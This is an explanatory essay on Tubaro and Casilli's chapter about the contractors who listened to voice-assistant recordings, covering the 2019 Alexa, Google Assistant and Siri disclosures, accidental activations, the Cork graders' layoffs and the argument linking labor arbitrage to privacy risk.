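# Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli on the human listeners behind voice assistants

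## The chapter and the work it describes

Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant are programs that answer spoken requests. They run on phones, computers and smart speakers, and they handle a lot of personal information. The EDPB (2022), the board of the European Union's data protection authorities, counts every command a user gives as personal information, along with the replies, such as the appointments in a calendar. Until press reports in 2019 made it widely known, few users realized that the companies paid people to listen to some of the recordings. These listeners transcribed what users had said, labeled background sounds, or judged whether the assistant had understood.

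*Human Listeners and Virtual Assistants*, by the sociologists Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli, is about the human listeners behind voice assistants. It is chapter 10 of *Digital Work in the Planetary Market* (2022), a collection edited by Mark Graham and Fabian Ferrari that MIT Press published with free access online. The book is about work that seems as if it could be done anywhere with an internet connection. Graham and Ferrari open with a rural Ugandan town where, by 2017, about 300 people were working in shifts. Many of them drew outlines around the cars, pavement and birds in photographs of North American suburbs, and most could not say what the client wanted with the images. A recording from somebody's kitchen can reveal far more about a person than a street photograph does, so who does the work, and where, can matter to the user too.

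The chapter's subtitle puts privacy next to labor arbitrage, which means saving money by moving a task to workers whose pay or legal protection is lower. People usually discuss the two separately, although the workers whose pay is at issue are the same people who listen to users. In the coverage of Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, Fortune's *Microsoft Will Continue Letting Workers Listen to Skype, Cortana Recordings* (2019) reported critics' complaint that Microsoft and its rivals had not properly told users that people might listen. Windows Central's *Microsoft contractors are reportedly paid $12-$14 per hour* covered wages.

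Tubaro is a research professor at the CNRS, France's national research center, and Casilli is a professor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris. They cofounded DiPLab, a research group on digital platform labor, and have continued to study data workers in several countries, most recently in *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), with Myriam Raymond and Lucy Neveux. Casilli also coordinated HUSH (*The HUman Supply cHain behind smart technologies*). ANR, the French research funding agency, gave the project 348,300 euros for 42 months from December 2019. It aimed to trace the chains that connect French and European companies, through online platforms, to people doing micro-work, which consists of short, standardized data tasks, often at piece rates. One of the project summary's two examples of micro-work is checking the transcripts that speech recognition software produces.

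### The path of a recording

A recording's path is easiest to follow on an Amazon Echo, because Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of a first-generation model and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. The microphone is always on, but at first the sound stays in the device. A recognition program checks sounds for the wake word, the phrase that switches the assistant on (such as "Alexa"), and gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.57 (0.43 while music is playing), the Echo treats the sound as its wake word. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counts as a near miss, and the Echo sends no audio to Amazon.

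Once a sound passes the threshold, a light comes on and the Echo starts streaming audio to Amazon, including about half a second from before the wake word. A more powerful recognizer on Amazon's servers then checks the wake word again. If this second check fails, the servers signal the Echo to stop, and the whole process lasts a second or two. If it succeeds, the servers turn the speech into text, identify the user's request and send back a spoken answer.

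The recording can stay on a server after the user has finished with the assistant. In 2020, Amazon and Google offered retention periods of three or 18 months, and Apple kept recordings for up to 24 months under a random identifier. Companies draw a sample of these recordings for human listeners. A listener plays a clip and either types or corrects its transcript, or grades whether the assistant recognized the words and responded properly.

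The corrected clip then goes back to the engineers, who can use it to train or test the software. In training, the software learns from the recording paired with its correct text. In testing, the engineers hold the correct text back and measure how far the software's transcription departs from it. The usual measure is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words the person said. If someone says "turn on the kitchen lights" and the software produces "turn on the chicken lights", the rate is 1/5, or 20 percent.

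This largely explains why software that already recognized speech still needed human listeners. Nobody can work out S or N without knowing what the person actually said, and the software's transcript can't settle that because it is what is being tested. A mistake made with high confidence looks just like correct text until somebody listens to the recording. People are also needed because speech varies so much. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) point out in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* that an assistant for the French market has to learn French accents, the names of French cities and celebrities, and local acronyms.

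Speech recognition has improved since then, and how much human work it still needs probably depends on the language. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025), ten transcribers in Mali worked about 36 hours for every hour of recorded Bambara. The paper attributes most of that time to the difficulty of writing a language that people mainly speak, so the figure doesn't apply to English or French.

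### Speech never meant for the device

A detector sensitive enough to catch every use of the wake word would also respond to many other sounds, so manufacturers have to balance missed calls against false detections. When a device wrongly detects its wake word and starts recording, this is called an accidental activation. Speech that wasn't addressed to the assistant is then handled like a request, and a human listener may hear it.

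Orange Cyberdefense's *Data I love you* recounts a case from May 2018 in which an Echo near Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's colleagues. Amazon said the device had misheard parts of the conversation as "Alexa", then as an instruction to send a message, and then as the colleague's name.

Schönherr and colleagues measured how easily the smart speakers of 2020 activated by mistake. They put 11 of them, from eight manufacturers, in a soundproof chamber about a meter from a loudspeaker, with a light sensor taped over each one's indicator light. Then they played 24-hour samples of television shows, American newscasts and the speech collections that researchers use to train recognizers, 13 days of English audio in all. They ran every sample twice and replayed each suspected false activation ten times. Two reviewers independently checked that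 nobody had said the wake word or anything related to it (a speaker that responded to "Alexander" instead of "Alexa" was not counted as a false activation).

Over the 13 days, the Cortana speaker was activated by accident 198 times. Amazon's devices had 100 accidental activations with the wake word "Alexa", 80 with "Computer", 67 with "Amazon" and 43 with "Echo". Google's speaker had 23 and Apple's had nine. Many of the phrases that triggered the speakers sound like the wake words, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri".

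The ranking is a poor guide to privacy, however. Cortana scored very badly, but only eight of the 197 activations that the team followed further got past the second check on Microsoft's servers. The rest would have sent out a second or two of sound. For other wake words, the servers repeated the device's mistake about half the time, and then ten seconds or more of speech could go out. Dividing the totals by 13 to get a daily rate (nearly eight for "Alexa") would also exaggerate an ordinary day at home, because no household plays speech around the clock. The experiment, which used sitcoms and audiobooks, establishes that misfires were common and often repeatable, but it doesn't establish how many private conversations reached a human listener. That depends on how the companies chose their samples. If they favored clips that the software had handled poorly, where corrections help most, accidental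 recordings would have made up a larger share of the listeners' queue than of all recordings.

### A transcriber for Cortana

A former Cortana contractor had described the job before the 2019 reports, in an interview published on May 18, 2018 by La Quadrature du Net, a French association that defends privacy online. When the news about Microsoft broke in summer 2019, a forum user pointed out in a thread called *Microsoft contractors are listening to select Skype calls and Cortana recordings* that the association had already told the story.

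According to Orange Cyberdefense's account of the interview, the clips averaged between 3 and 15 seconds, and each transcriber handled 120 to 170 an hour, or one every 21 to 30 seconds. At the faster pace, a 15-second clip left about six seconds for the rest of the work, which included tagging background sounds that might explain why Cortana had misunderstood one sentence or handled another well.

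Documents leaked to Motherboard, the investigative arm of Vice, support this seemingly implausible pace. Based on those documents, Windows Central reports that some Microsoft contractors handled up to 200 Cortana clips an hour. At that rate, pay of $12 to $14 an hour comes to six or seven cents a clip.

In 2018, Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a woman with much the same job, whom they call J. She had spent six months improving the French version of an assistant from "a major technology multinational". Her clips, too, usually ran from 3 to 15 seconds. She compared each one with its automatic transcript and corrected misunderstandings, spelling and verb endings. Then she tagged any sound that could explain the assistant's performance. She knew that others were doing the same work in other European countries and languages, under the same guidelines. J. and the Cortana contractor are so similar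 that they may be the same person, so it's safer to count their accounts as one.

### Trainer, verifier, imitator

J. started work after the software was already on sale, which her interviewers had not expected. They had gone into their fieldwork thinking that micro-work comes at the start of AI production, when people create or label the data that software then learns from. The fieldwork, in France in 2017 and 2018, included a questionnaire that 908 workers on the platform Foule Factory completed, follow-up interviews with some of them, and longer interviews with people working for other platforms.

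So they widened the scheme. In the terms of the paper's title, a *trainer* prepares data. Some of the workers in the study recorded themselves asking about the weather in five different ways, and others drew circles around tomatoes in pictures of salads. An *imitator* does a job that customers believe a machine is doing, either because the machine does not exist yet or because it gets stuck. Google Duplex, an assistant that phoned restaurants to make reservations, still relied on people for up to a quarter of its calls in May 2019. A *verifier* checks and corrects the output of a system that is already running, and J. is the paper's main example.

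Human listeners like J. therefore belong with the verifiers, though Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between the categories are loose. Her corrections became training data, as a trainer's labels do. Users didn't know about her, which brings her close to the imitators, who stand in for a failing program. But the assistant answered users without her, well or badly, and she heard the exchanges only afterwards.

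For privacy, the most important distinction is between trainers and verifiers. Someone paid to read sentences into a phone knows that a stranger will use the recording. A verifier can't use such recordings, because she has to check how the software copes with real customers, who mumble, have the radio on and follow no script. She therefore has to listen to people using the assistant, who may not know that a stranger will hear them unless they have specifically agreed to it.

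Tubaro and colleagues also argue that verification will always be needed, because as AI products reach more and more varied users, somebody will have to check that the results are good enough. That seems right, but it is less obvious that people must do so much of the checking, or that they must be outside contractors working at one clip every half minute. A study of French micro-workers from 2018 can't settle either point. It does record that J. "loudly deplored" the privacy leaks she came across in the job. Tubaro and colleagues suggest that such leaks, and the damage they could do to a company's reputation, are part of the reason the platforms kept so quiet about this kind of work.

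## What was disclosed in 2019 about Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri

The companies stayed silent until workers began talking to reporters. Many workers had signed agreements that forbade this, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg wrote about Alexa in April 2019. In July, VRT NWS, the news service of Belgium's Dutch-language public broadcaster, covered Google Assistant, and The Guardian covered Siri. Similar news about Microsoft and Facebook followed in August. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook had people check transcripts of voice chats from its Messenger app.

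### Alexa

Bloomberg's report of April 10 drew on seven people who had worked on Amazon's review program. According to the report, as reprinted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), Amazon had thousands of people listening to recordings from customers' homes and offices. They included contractors and full-time Amazon employees, at sites that included Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. The Bucharest office filled the top three floors of a building with no Amazon sign outside.

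Two people who worked there said a listener got through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. That is one every 32 seconds without a break, a little slower than the Cortana transcriber's pace. The 1,000 figure is a maximum from a single site, so it is weak evidence of an average day in Boston.

Most of the work was dull. One man in Boston searched the recordings for "Taylor Swift" and noted that the user meant the musician. But listeners also heard a woman singing off key in the shower and a child screaming for help. They shared clips in internal chat rooms when they couldn't make out a word, and sometimes because they found them funny.

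Bloomberg reported that two workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Two employees in Romania said they had asked for guidance on such recordings and were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. Bloomberg did not say whether these were the same two people, or whether anyone had asked about that particular recording. Amazon said it had procedures for workers who heard something distressing.

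Amazon's list of frequently asked questions said that the company used customers' requests to Alexa to train its software, but did not mention that people listened to them. A privacy setting let users stop their recordings from being used to develop new features, but Amazon acknowledged that people might still review those recordings.

The listeners' screens showed an account number, the customer's first name and the device's serial number. Amazon maintained that employees had no "direct access" to information that could identify the person or the account. But two weeks later, five employees told Bloomberg that some listeners could see the geographic coordinates that Amazon stored so that Alexa could suggest a nearby restaurant or give the local weather. While Bloomberg watched, one team member pasted a user's coordinates into Google Maps and, in less than a minute, found what looked like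 the customer's house and address. The Daily Herald ran Bloomberg's story as *Amazon's Alexa reviewers can access customers' home addresses*.

A smaller group had a tool that showed home and work addresses, phone numbers and, if the customer had shared them, the names and numbers of contacts. If someone said "Send a message to Laura," a reviewer could use the contacts to check that the transcriber had spelled the name as it appeared in the list. Bloomberg found no sign that anyone had used the data to track a customer down. Amazon now said that only a limited number of employees had access to such tools, though two employees believed that most of the group had been able to use the mapping data until recently. After the first report, some listeners arrived at work to find that Amazon had taken away some of their software.

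In the summer, DW's *Polish workers listen in on German Alexa users* (2019) relayed a report in the newspaper Welt am Sonntag that workers hired by an agency in Poland could hear German customers. Amazon admitted that it employed temporary workers for transcription and that some worked from home.

### Google Assistant

A man who worked for one of Google's subcontractors showed VRT NWS reporters the system that reviewers used, and the reporters listened to more than 1,000 recordings. NL Times' *Google listening in on Dutch conversations* describes the source as a Belgian reviewer, who also shared the recordings with the Dutch broadcaster NOS. According to VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, thousands of people around the world used the system, about a dozen of them for Dutch.

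In 153 of the recordings, nobody had said "Okay Google." These accidental activations captured bedroom conversations, parents talking to their children, heated arguments and business calls. One reviewer transcribed a clip of a woman in obvious distress, and VRT NWS learned that there were no clear guidelines for such cases. The only specific instructions on sensitive material concerned account numbers and passwords.

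The 153 clips make up about 15 percent of the leak, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all Google recordings that started by accident. VRT NWS reported that Google sent reviewers the commands its software had trouble analyzing. That selection likely raised the share, and the leaker also had a reason to pick striking recordings.

Google replaced the user's name with a serial number before a reviewer heard the clip, but the reporters still found some of the speakers, who had given their addresses aloud. A couple in the Flemish town of Waasmunster recognized their son and grandchild at once. Reviewers also often learned who was speaking, because they had to spell names correctly and so looked up unfamiliar people, streets and companies on Google or Facebook.

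Google told users in its terms that it stored their recordings, but did not mention that people might listen to them. In a video from Google's Dutch branch, employees assured viewers that Google did not eavesdrop.

In its first response, *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*, Google treated the leak as the offense, saying that a reviewer had broken its data security policies and that it would take action. Google added that it instructed reviewers to transcribe only speech directed at Google and to leave out background conversations and other noises. One of VRT NWS's sources, however, described writing out every cough. The rules may have varied between projects, but a reviewer has to hear a background conversation before deciding to leave it out.

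Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, quickly opened proceedings to ban Google from having people review recordings for three months. He oversaw Google in Germany, but Ireland's authority had the lead in Europe because Google's European headquarters are there. EU law let him act on his own only if there was an urgent need, and for no more than three months. CDRinfo's *Google to Stop Assistant Speech Data Transcription in EU* (2019) quotes his office's announcement that Google had assured the office nobody would transcribe recordings in the EU for at least three months from August 1.

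Accounts differ on whether this amounted to a ban. The commissioner's office says in its annual report, HmbBfDI's *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2019* (2020), that it prohibited the reviews and that Google complied. The headline of The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) refers to an order, but the article describes Google suspending the work to preempt one. Google says in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings* that it told the regulator on July 26 that it had already stopped. The announcement from the time fits best with a voluntary halt under threat of an order. The regulator did set terms for restarting the reviews. Google would need users' active consent to storing the audio and would have to warn them about accidental recordings.

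### Siri

Bloomberg's April report had already mentioned in passing that people also checked Siri's work, but The Guardian revealed what they heard in a story published on July 26. An anonymous contractor told the paper that graders, as Apple called them, regularly overheard medical details, drug deals, business negotiations and couples having sex. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) noted that even the sound of a zipper could activate Siri.

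Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) reported that graders heard under 1 percent of daily activations, often for only a few seconds each. Some clips came with the user's location, contacts or app data. A month later, Apple said the share was less than 0.2 percent of requests.

Much of the work took place in Cork, Ireland, where the contractors GlobeTech and Lionbridge supplied the staff. In the Irish Examiner's *Apple contractors listened to 1,000 Siri recordings per shift, says former employee*, a former GlobeTech employee said that graders regularly heard more than 1,000 clips a shift. They noted whether Siri had come on by accident and whether it could have helped with the request. Most of the speakers had Canadian, Australian or British accents, and a smaller team covered other European languages. The graders were not allowed to say that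 they worked for Apple.

This former employee sounded less alarmed than The Guardian's source. The employee said that the clips were mostly ordinary commands, with personal details only "occasionally," and that the users were anonymous, but objected that nobody had asked for their consent. Thomas le Bonniec, a sociology graduate whom GlobeTech recruited in 2019, remembers hearing people talk about their cancer or their dead relatives when they had not meant to activate Siri. The accounts can be reconciled, since a grader who heard 1,000 clips a shift would hear ten private moments a day even if 99 percent of the clips were about alarms and the weather.

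Hugo Gutiérrez of the Spanish newspaper El País found that Apple's subcontracted transcribers received a monthly salary instead of payment per recording. He described their conditions as much better than those of the people who did nearly identical work for Google. His reporting appears in translation in *Apple Contractors “Regularly Hear Confidential Details” on Siri Recordings* (2019).

### How well the companies' defense holds up

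All three companies stressed how few recordings their reviewers heard. Google said that reviewers listened to around 0.2 percent of recordings, while Amazon described an "extremely small sample" without giving a number. Nothing in the leaks contradicts these claims, and the share matters for an individual user. If a company picked 0.2 percent of recordings at random, somebody who made ten requests a day could expect reviewers to hear about seven of them in a year.

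According to local reports, GlobeTech had about 300 workers. If each graded 1,000 clips a day, this one contractor would have handled 300,000. The true number was probably lower, because some staff may have had slower transcription work, but it would still be large on all but very low estimates.

The companies also said they had detached recordings from the speakers' identities. This claim holds up best for Apple. The former grader in Cork confirmed that users were anonymous, and Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) explains that a random identifier replaced the Apple ID or phone number on Siri's data. But a clip with a location and a few contacts attached could still identify someone. Google removed speakers' names, but the speakers said them in the recordings. Amazon's claim was the weakest, since some of its staff could look up where a customer lived. The word "direct"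 may have kept Amazon's statement technically true, but the statement would have misled customers who read it.

Amazon said it protected confidentiality through encryption, audits, restricted access and zero tolerance for abuse, which may partly explain why nobody found a case of a listener pursuing a user. But confidentiality rules did not stop workers from sharing amusing clips in Amazon's chat rooms, or keep about a thousand Google recordings from reaching reporters. In Cork, GlobeTech's staff had to give up their personal phones at work only after The Guardian's story. The agreements that protected users' secrets also stopped workers from telling users that they were listening, so it is hard to count secrecy purely as a safeguard.

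The strongest argument is that the software needs human checks. Newcomb (2019) also made it in *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I*, and Bloomberg's report added examples from other languages. The French "avec sa" can sound like "Alexa" to the software, and the Spanish "hecho" like "Echo."

But the argument supports listening to real recordings, and the complaint was mostly about doing so without telling anyone. Google and Apple both planned to resume with users who had agreed, which suggests that they could manage without recordings from everyone else. Volunteers are not a random sample, though, and if speakers of some dialect rarely sign up, the software could go on misunderstanding them. Google evidently finds this drawback acceptable, since it says on an undated help page that it trains most of its speech models by a method that begins with audio samples from people who have given explicit consent.

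### What changed for users

Amazon never suspended its program. In early August it extended its existing opt-out so that humans would no longer review the recordings of customers who opted out, a spokesperson told VentureBeat. TechCrunch pointed out that customers had to understand the risk and opt out themselves, and that Amazon's mention of human reviewers was deep in the settings.

Google and Apple stopped the work worldwide, and both apologized. In September, Google promised in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* that reviewers would hear only users who had turned on audio storage and then confirmed that choice. Apple announced on August 28 that it would no longer keep recordings by default. Grading would resume in the fall with users who opted in, and Apple would continue using computer-generated transcripts from everyone else. Apple was the only one of the three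 companies to promise that its own employees would do all the listening.

| | Alexa | Google Assistant | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review in August 2019 | Continued | Paused worldwide | Paused worldwide |
| Whose recordings people could hear afterward | Anyone who had not opted out | Users who confirmed the audio setting | Users who opted in |
| Deletion | On the user's request, by app, website or voice command | Automatic for most stored audio older than a few months | No audio kept by default |
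| Accidental recordings | No specific promise | Better filtering before review | Staff would "work to delete" them |
| Who would listen | No announced change | No announced change | Apple employees only |

For most people the second row matters more than the others, because most customers probably never open the settings menu. The company can use their recordings under an opt-out but not under an opt-in.

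Accidental recordings are harder to deal with. Graders had decided whether a user meant to wake Siri, so Apple's promise to delete accidental clips may in practice have meant deleting them after somebody had listened. The owner's consent is also not enough, because, as the Hamburg regulator pointed out in its report, an assistant can pick up relatives, colleagues and visitors who didn't choose the owner's settings.

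### What happened to the graders in Cork

Apple's suspension of the project protected users immediately and put the graders out of work within weeks. GlobeTech first sent its staff home on paid leave. One of them told The Echo, in *Outrage over sacking of workers employed to listen to Apple Siri*, that the firm kept blaming a technical issue while news outlets were already reporting that Apple had stopped the project on purpose.

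On Saturday, August 17, Apple told GlobeTech that it was ending the work altogether. GlobeTech told its staff the following Tuesday and terminated their employment. Most of its contracts lasted only as long as a client's project, and the firm told employees that it owed them no notice. As a goodwill gesture, it reportedly gave them a week's pay plus pay for unused holiday. Some had moved to Cork from other continents for the job. According to Mick Barry, a member of the Irish parliament, GlobeTech told some workers from outside the EU that they had to leave the country by September 2.

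The number of people who lost their jobs is uncertain. The Cork papers reported about 300, while RTE News, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that "dozens" of graders were left without work at GlobeTech and at contractors in other countries. Apple did not confirm a figure. It had been paying the two firms for a level of service, not for a set number of workers, according to The Irish Times' *Siri ‘grading’ contractors can apply for new roles, Apple says*. Three hundred seems the better estimate because it comes from reporters closer to the staff.

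Lionbridge's workers fared somewhat better, with paid leave until September 10. By then Apple was already rebuilding the team in-house. In an email seen by O'Brien, it described rehiring the former graders as its "first priority". O'Brien's *Apple seeks to rehire hundreds of workers for new Siri programme* reported that Apple was thought to be creating more than 400 jobs. Apple confirmed on September 2 that GlobeTech's former staff could apply too, but some of them were supposed to have left Ireland by that day.

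iMore's *Apple responds to privacy concerns with in-house Siri Grading positions* cites more than 150 job advertisements later that month, across sites including Cork, Cupertino, Hyderabad, Singapore and Shenzhen, with nearly 30 of them in Ireland. This is lower than the figure of 400 but doesn't disprove it, because one advertisement can cover several posts. It is unclear how many of the original graders got their work back.

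Less is known about the other companies' listeners. Amazon's kept working. Gutiérrez's comparison implies that Google paid its subcontracted transcribers per recording. If so, a pause would have cut off their income immediately, but it is not clear what happened to them.

Working directly for Apple brought better terms, but not a permanent job. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Apple had told a team in San Diego to move to Austin, Texas, or lose their roles. Years earlier, the team had consisted mostly of contractors who listened to Siri requests. Apple offered $7,000 to those who moved. Those who refused would get four weeks' pay, another week's pay for each year at the company, and six months of health insurance.

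## How the chapter links privacy risk to outsourced labor

Graham and Ferrari (2025) summarize the chapter in *Введение к книге «Цифровая работа на планетарном рынке»*, the Russian translation of their introduction to the book. They write that outside workers often do the monotonous, tightly regulated annotation that voice assistants need. According to their summary, Tubaro and Casilli see privacy violations and the use of labor cost differences as two aspects of the same phenomenon. They also argue that the people who listen to recordings do more than transcribe and label conversations to train the software.

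The fuller argument below is based on that summary and the two sociologists' other works, not on the chapter itself, so it does not establish what data the chapter uses, which countries and contractors it discusses, or what it proposes.

The subtitle, "Privacy and Labor Arbitrage", is ambiguous. "Arbitrage" may apply only to labor, or also to privacy, with companies sending recordings to places where data protection is weaker. The editors' summary favors the first reading, because it describes violating privacy and exploiting differences in labor costs. A translated summary by other people is not conclusive, but some of the locations used in 2019 also support that reading. Agency workers in Poland listened to Amazon's German customers, and Amazon had an office in Romania. Both countries had lower wages than Germany but the same EU data protection law. Amazon's listeners in India and Costa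 Rica were outside the EU, where a company could in principle benefit from both lower wages and weaker data protection.

Casilli recounts in *Platform Labor* that he studied how digital technologies affect privacy and health, partly with Tubaro, before he turned to the work behind those technologies.

### The argument in steps

1. Voice assistants need a great deal of human work, even after they go on sale. Tubaro and Casilli (2019), in *Micro-work, Artificial Intelligence and the Automotive Industry*, describe AI production as labor-intensive and dependent on people who label, correct and sort data for little pay. Tubaro and colleagues extended the point to assistants a year later, with J., who corrected transcripts for a product already in use.
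2. Companies get much of this work cheaply, from people they do not employ. Casilli (2017) described digital economies as increasingly reliant on tasks outsourced to developing and emerging countries. According to the project summary that he wrote for ANR, micro-workers are independent contractors or sometimes just "participants" of a platform.
3. In the case of voice assistants, the raw material is what users have said. In a later interview with the Portuguese weekly Expresso, published in English by Leiderfarb as *AI depends on millions of poor micro-workers*, Casilli described workers receiving three-second snippets of conversation, "probably recorded by a Siri", and checking the transcripts.
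4. Users don't know about these workers because companies keep them out of sight. Casilli prefers the French word *invisibilisé*, "made invisible", since somebody has made an effort to hide the work.

Tubaro and Casilli conclude that outsourcing, which saves a company money on wages, also exposes its users' speech to strangers.

If "two sides of the same coin" means only this, the argument is hard to fault wherever outside workers do the listening, but it is also rather modest. If a hospital hired an agency to type up its records, its payroll savings and its patients' exposure would be connected in the same way, but that wouldn't show whether the agency made a leak more likely. The more interesting claim is that cheap, outsourced listening is worse for privacy than the same listening by a company's own well-paid staff. That claim needs a further premise about how pay and contracts affect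 what happens to recordings, and the four steps don't include one.

### What a company saves on a clip

A hypothetical example shows how labor arbitrage works. Suppose a listener gets through 120 clips an hour, about the pace that Orange Cyberdefense reports for the slower Cortana transcribers. Each clip then costs 12.5 cents in labor at $15 an hour and 2.5 cents at $3. For a million clips, moving the work to the lower-paid listeners would save the company $100,000, cutting the labor cost from $125,000 to $25,000.

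The wages in the example are plausible. Microsoft's contractors reportedly earned $12 to $14 an hour for work on Cortana. Casilli told Leiderfarb that, according to colleagues at Oxford, average pay on micro-work platforms is at most $2 an hour. But that average covers many kinds of small tasks, and listening to speech may pay better than clicking on pictures.

A hundred thousand dollars is very little to Apple or Amazon. But a million clips is also very little. At the high estimate of 300,000 clips a day, GlobeTech's team in Cork would have finished a million in under four days. Over 250 working days, a difference of ten cents a clip would come to $7.5 million. (Nobody could have paid $3 an hour in Ireland, so this shows the scale of the work and not what Apple saved.)

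Lower wages could also affect privacy, however careful the workers are. With $125,000, the company in the example could have a million clips heard at the higher wage or five million at the lower one. It could also have two people check every clip for five cents, still less than half the cost of one person at $15 an hour. The transcripts might well be better, but two strangers instead of one would hear each clip. It is unknown whether any company responded to low wages by listening more. The sample size may depend on what the engineers need, in which case cheaper labor would only save money.

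Graham and Ferrari describe the business logic in similar terms. Their introduction draws on the geographer Jamie Peck, who sees offshoring as fundamentally a way to reduce and contain costs. Workers have to live somewhere, while the firms that buy their labor can look for the cheapest and most compliant workforce. The editors ask why anyone would invest in a local labor market if the next worker is only a click away. A company following this logic also has little reason to spend weeks teaching listeners how to handle a recording of a medical appointment.

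### Who pays if a recording leaks

The user bears the most direct harm, and often nobody can repair it. A company can delete its copy of a bedroom conversation, but it can't make a listener forget what they heard. The company may lose customers or pay a fine, its contractor may lose the contract, and the contractor's staff may lose their jobs, as the graders in Cork did.

So the company that saves the money doesn't bear the whole risk. In the invented example, suppose a leak would cost the company $5 million and do another $5 million worth of harm to users, which the company never has to pay for. Moving the million clips saves $100,000, so the company benefits unless the move raises the chance of a leak by more than two percentage points. Counting everybody's losses, the move is a bad one if it raises the chance by more than one percentage point. If the true increase is one and a half points,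 the company still benefits, but the expected harm to users is greater than the company's gain.

In *Automation, fauxtomation, and the future of work*, Casilli (2022) cites an article in which he and Tubaro used the phrase "transfer of risk" to describe what happened to platform workers during the pandemic. The article is about Covid-19, not voice recordings, but the idea applies to them quite well. Just as a firm that buys work by the task can leave workers to deal with a sudden loss of income, a firm that collects speech can leave speakers to deal with any embarrassment the recordings cause.

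Whether outsourcing makes a leak more likely depends on the details. A subcontractor adds managers between the company that writes the rules and the person who hears the clip, which can make it unclear whom to ask about a disturbing recording. Outsourcing doesn't have to create more copies of the audio, though. According to the ANR summary, Microsoft and Google have their own micro-work platforms, UHRS and RaterHub, so an outside worker can log in to a system that the client controls. But as Google found, a closed system is limited protection against someone determined to show it to a reporter.

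Piece rates reward speed. In the example, a listener earns 2.5 cents a clip, so stopping for five minutes to report an accidental recording means losing ten clips, or 25 cents. Many would presumably transcribe the recording and move on. But someone in a hurry also has less time to replay a funny clip for a colleague or look up the speaker on Facebook, so piece rates could reduce some kinds of misuse while making reports of problems less likely.

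Working from home has similarly mixed effects. Relatives can overhear clips, and no supervisor can collect phones at the door, as GlobeTech eventually did. But home workers also cannot pass clips around an office. Amazon's Polish temporary workers, some of whom listened at home, may have posed either more or less danger to German customers than the staff of a guarded office.

The effect of turnover is easier to predict. If a company keeps 100 listening posts filled and people stay six months on average, about 200 people will start the job in a year. If they stay four years, about 25 will. With high turnover, far more people therefore know things about users, and each has less to lose by talking. Motherboard described the Microsoft contractors' tasks as laborious and repetitive, and people probably don't stay long in poorly paid work of that kind.

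Confidentiality agreements are meant to solve this. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft pointed to its contractors' agreements when the Cortana story broke, but Fortune doubted that users would find this comforting. An agreement can deter gossip if the worker values the job or fears a lawsuit. A worker on a short contract has less to lose, and suing a freelancer in another country over a few cents' worth of work would be expensive and, unless the leak were serious, pointless. The same agreement may also frighten a conscientious worker out of telling a regulator that the device is recording people by mistake, which could let the problem continue for longer.

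Of these mechanisms, turnover and piece rates seem hard to dismiss because they are common in low-paid work. But nobody has measured how often recordings are lost or leaked per thousand hours of listening by employees and by contractors.

 Without that comparison, the claim that outsourcing makes leaks more likely is a reasonable suspicion.

### Objections to the link

Well-paid employees can misuse recordings too, and Amazon's listeners included full-time staff, although the editors' introduction calls them contractors. The most alarming thing about Amazon's program was that the software's permissions let some listeners see coordinates and find a customer's house. Higher pay would not have changed that. Senior employees often have access to more data than temporary transcribers do, so bringing the work in-house could even expose recordings to people who can identify the speakers more easily.

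This seriously weakens the claim that outsourcing is generally worse for privacy. It is less of a problem for the modest version of the thesis, which doesn't require contractors to be less honest than employees. It also doesn't affect the possibility that low wages lead companies to have people listen to more clips.

Language poses a different difficulty. Casilli says that the worker checks the transcript "as a native speaker", so a company can't send Dutch recordings to whichever country is cheapest. The first-hand account in Non.copyriot's *AI Capitalism's Hidden Labor* shows how exacting the work could be. Before correcting any transcripts, the writer had to study a long Google style guide for one language, with rules on capitals, the spaces after a period and when to add a dollar sign to a number.

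Casilli replies that the market for data work is organized by language and often follows old colonial ties. He told Leiderfarb that French-speaking Africa tends to work for France, Spanish-speaking countries for Spain or the United States, and India and Bangladesh for Britain or the United States. He also gave exceptions, such as Egyptians working for Chinese platforms. After studying digital workers for five years, Graham and Anwar reached a compatible conclusion in *The global gig economy*, that a planetary labor market exists to take advantage of geography and doesn't do away with it.

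The reply works well for French, Spanish and English but less well for Dutch, and even for French it isn't perfect. Someone in Madagascar may speak excellent French but not recognize a minor celebrity from Lille or a local acronym, and J.'s assistant had to learn such things. The book's description calls labor "geographically sticky", which seems right for this job.

Labor arbitrage can also happen within one country. A company can save money by replacing an employee with an agency worker in the same city, or with someone whose contract ends when the project does. In Cork, for example, the work stayed in a rich country, but GlobeTech's staff lacked job security. Scarce language skills don't guarantee decent pay either. According to its subtitle, the Non.copyriot account explains how to work for big technology companies for less than the minimum wage.

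### Secrecy as a common cause

Perhaps poor pay and harm to privacy occur together because companies hide the work, not because one causes the other. There is plenty of evidence that companies hide it. Lee (2019), in *Big tech, privacy, and who's really listening*, found that the word "human" did not appear in the privacy policies for Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant. Facebook's policy used it once, in a passage about verifying that the user was human. By then Microsoft's policy mentioned "manual (human) methods", but the policy for Skype's translation service, quoted by Fortune, said that "sentences and automatic transcripts are analyzed" without specifying who analyzed them. According to Truthdig's *Is Your Smart Speaker Listening In on You?*, Amazon's marketing described Alexa as living in the cloud and "always getting smarter".

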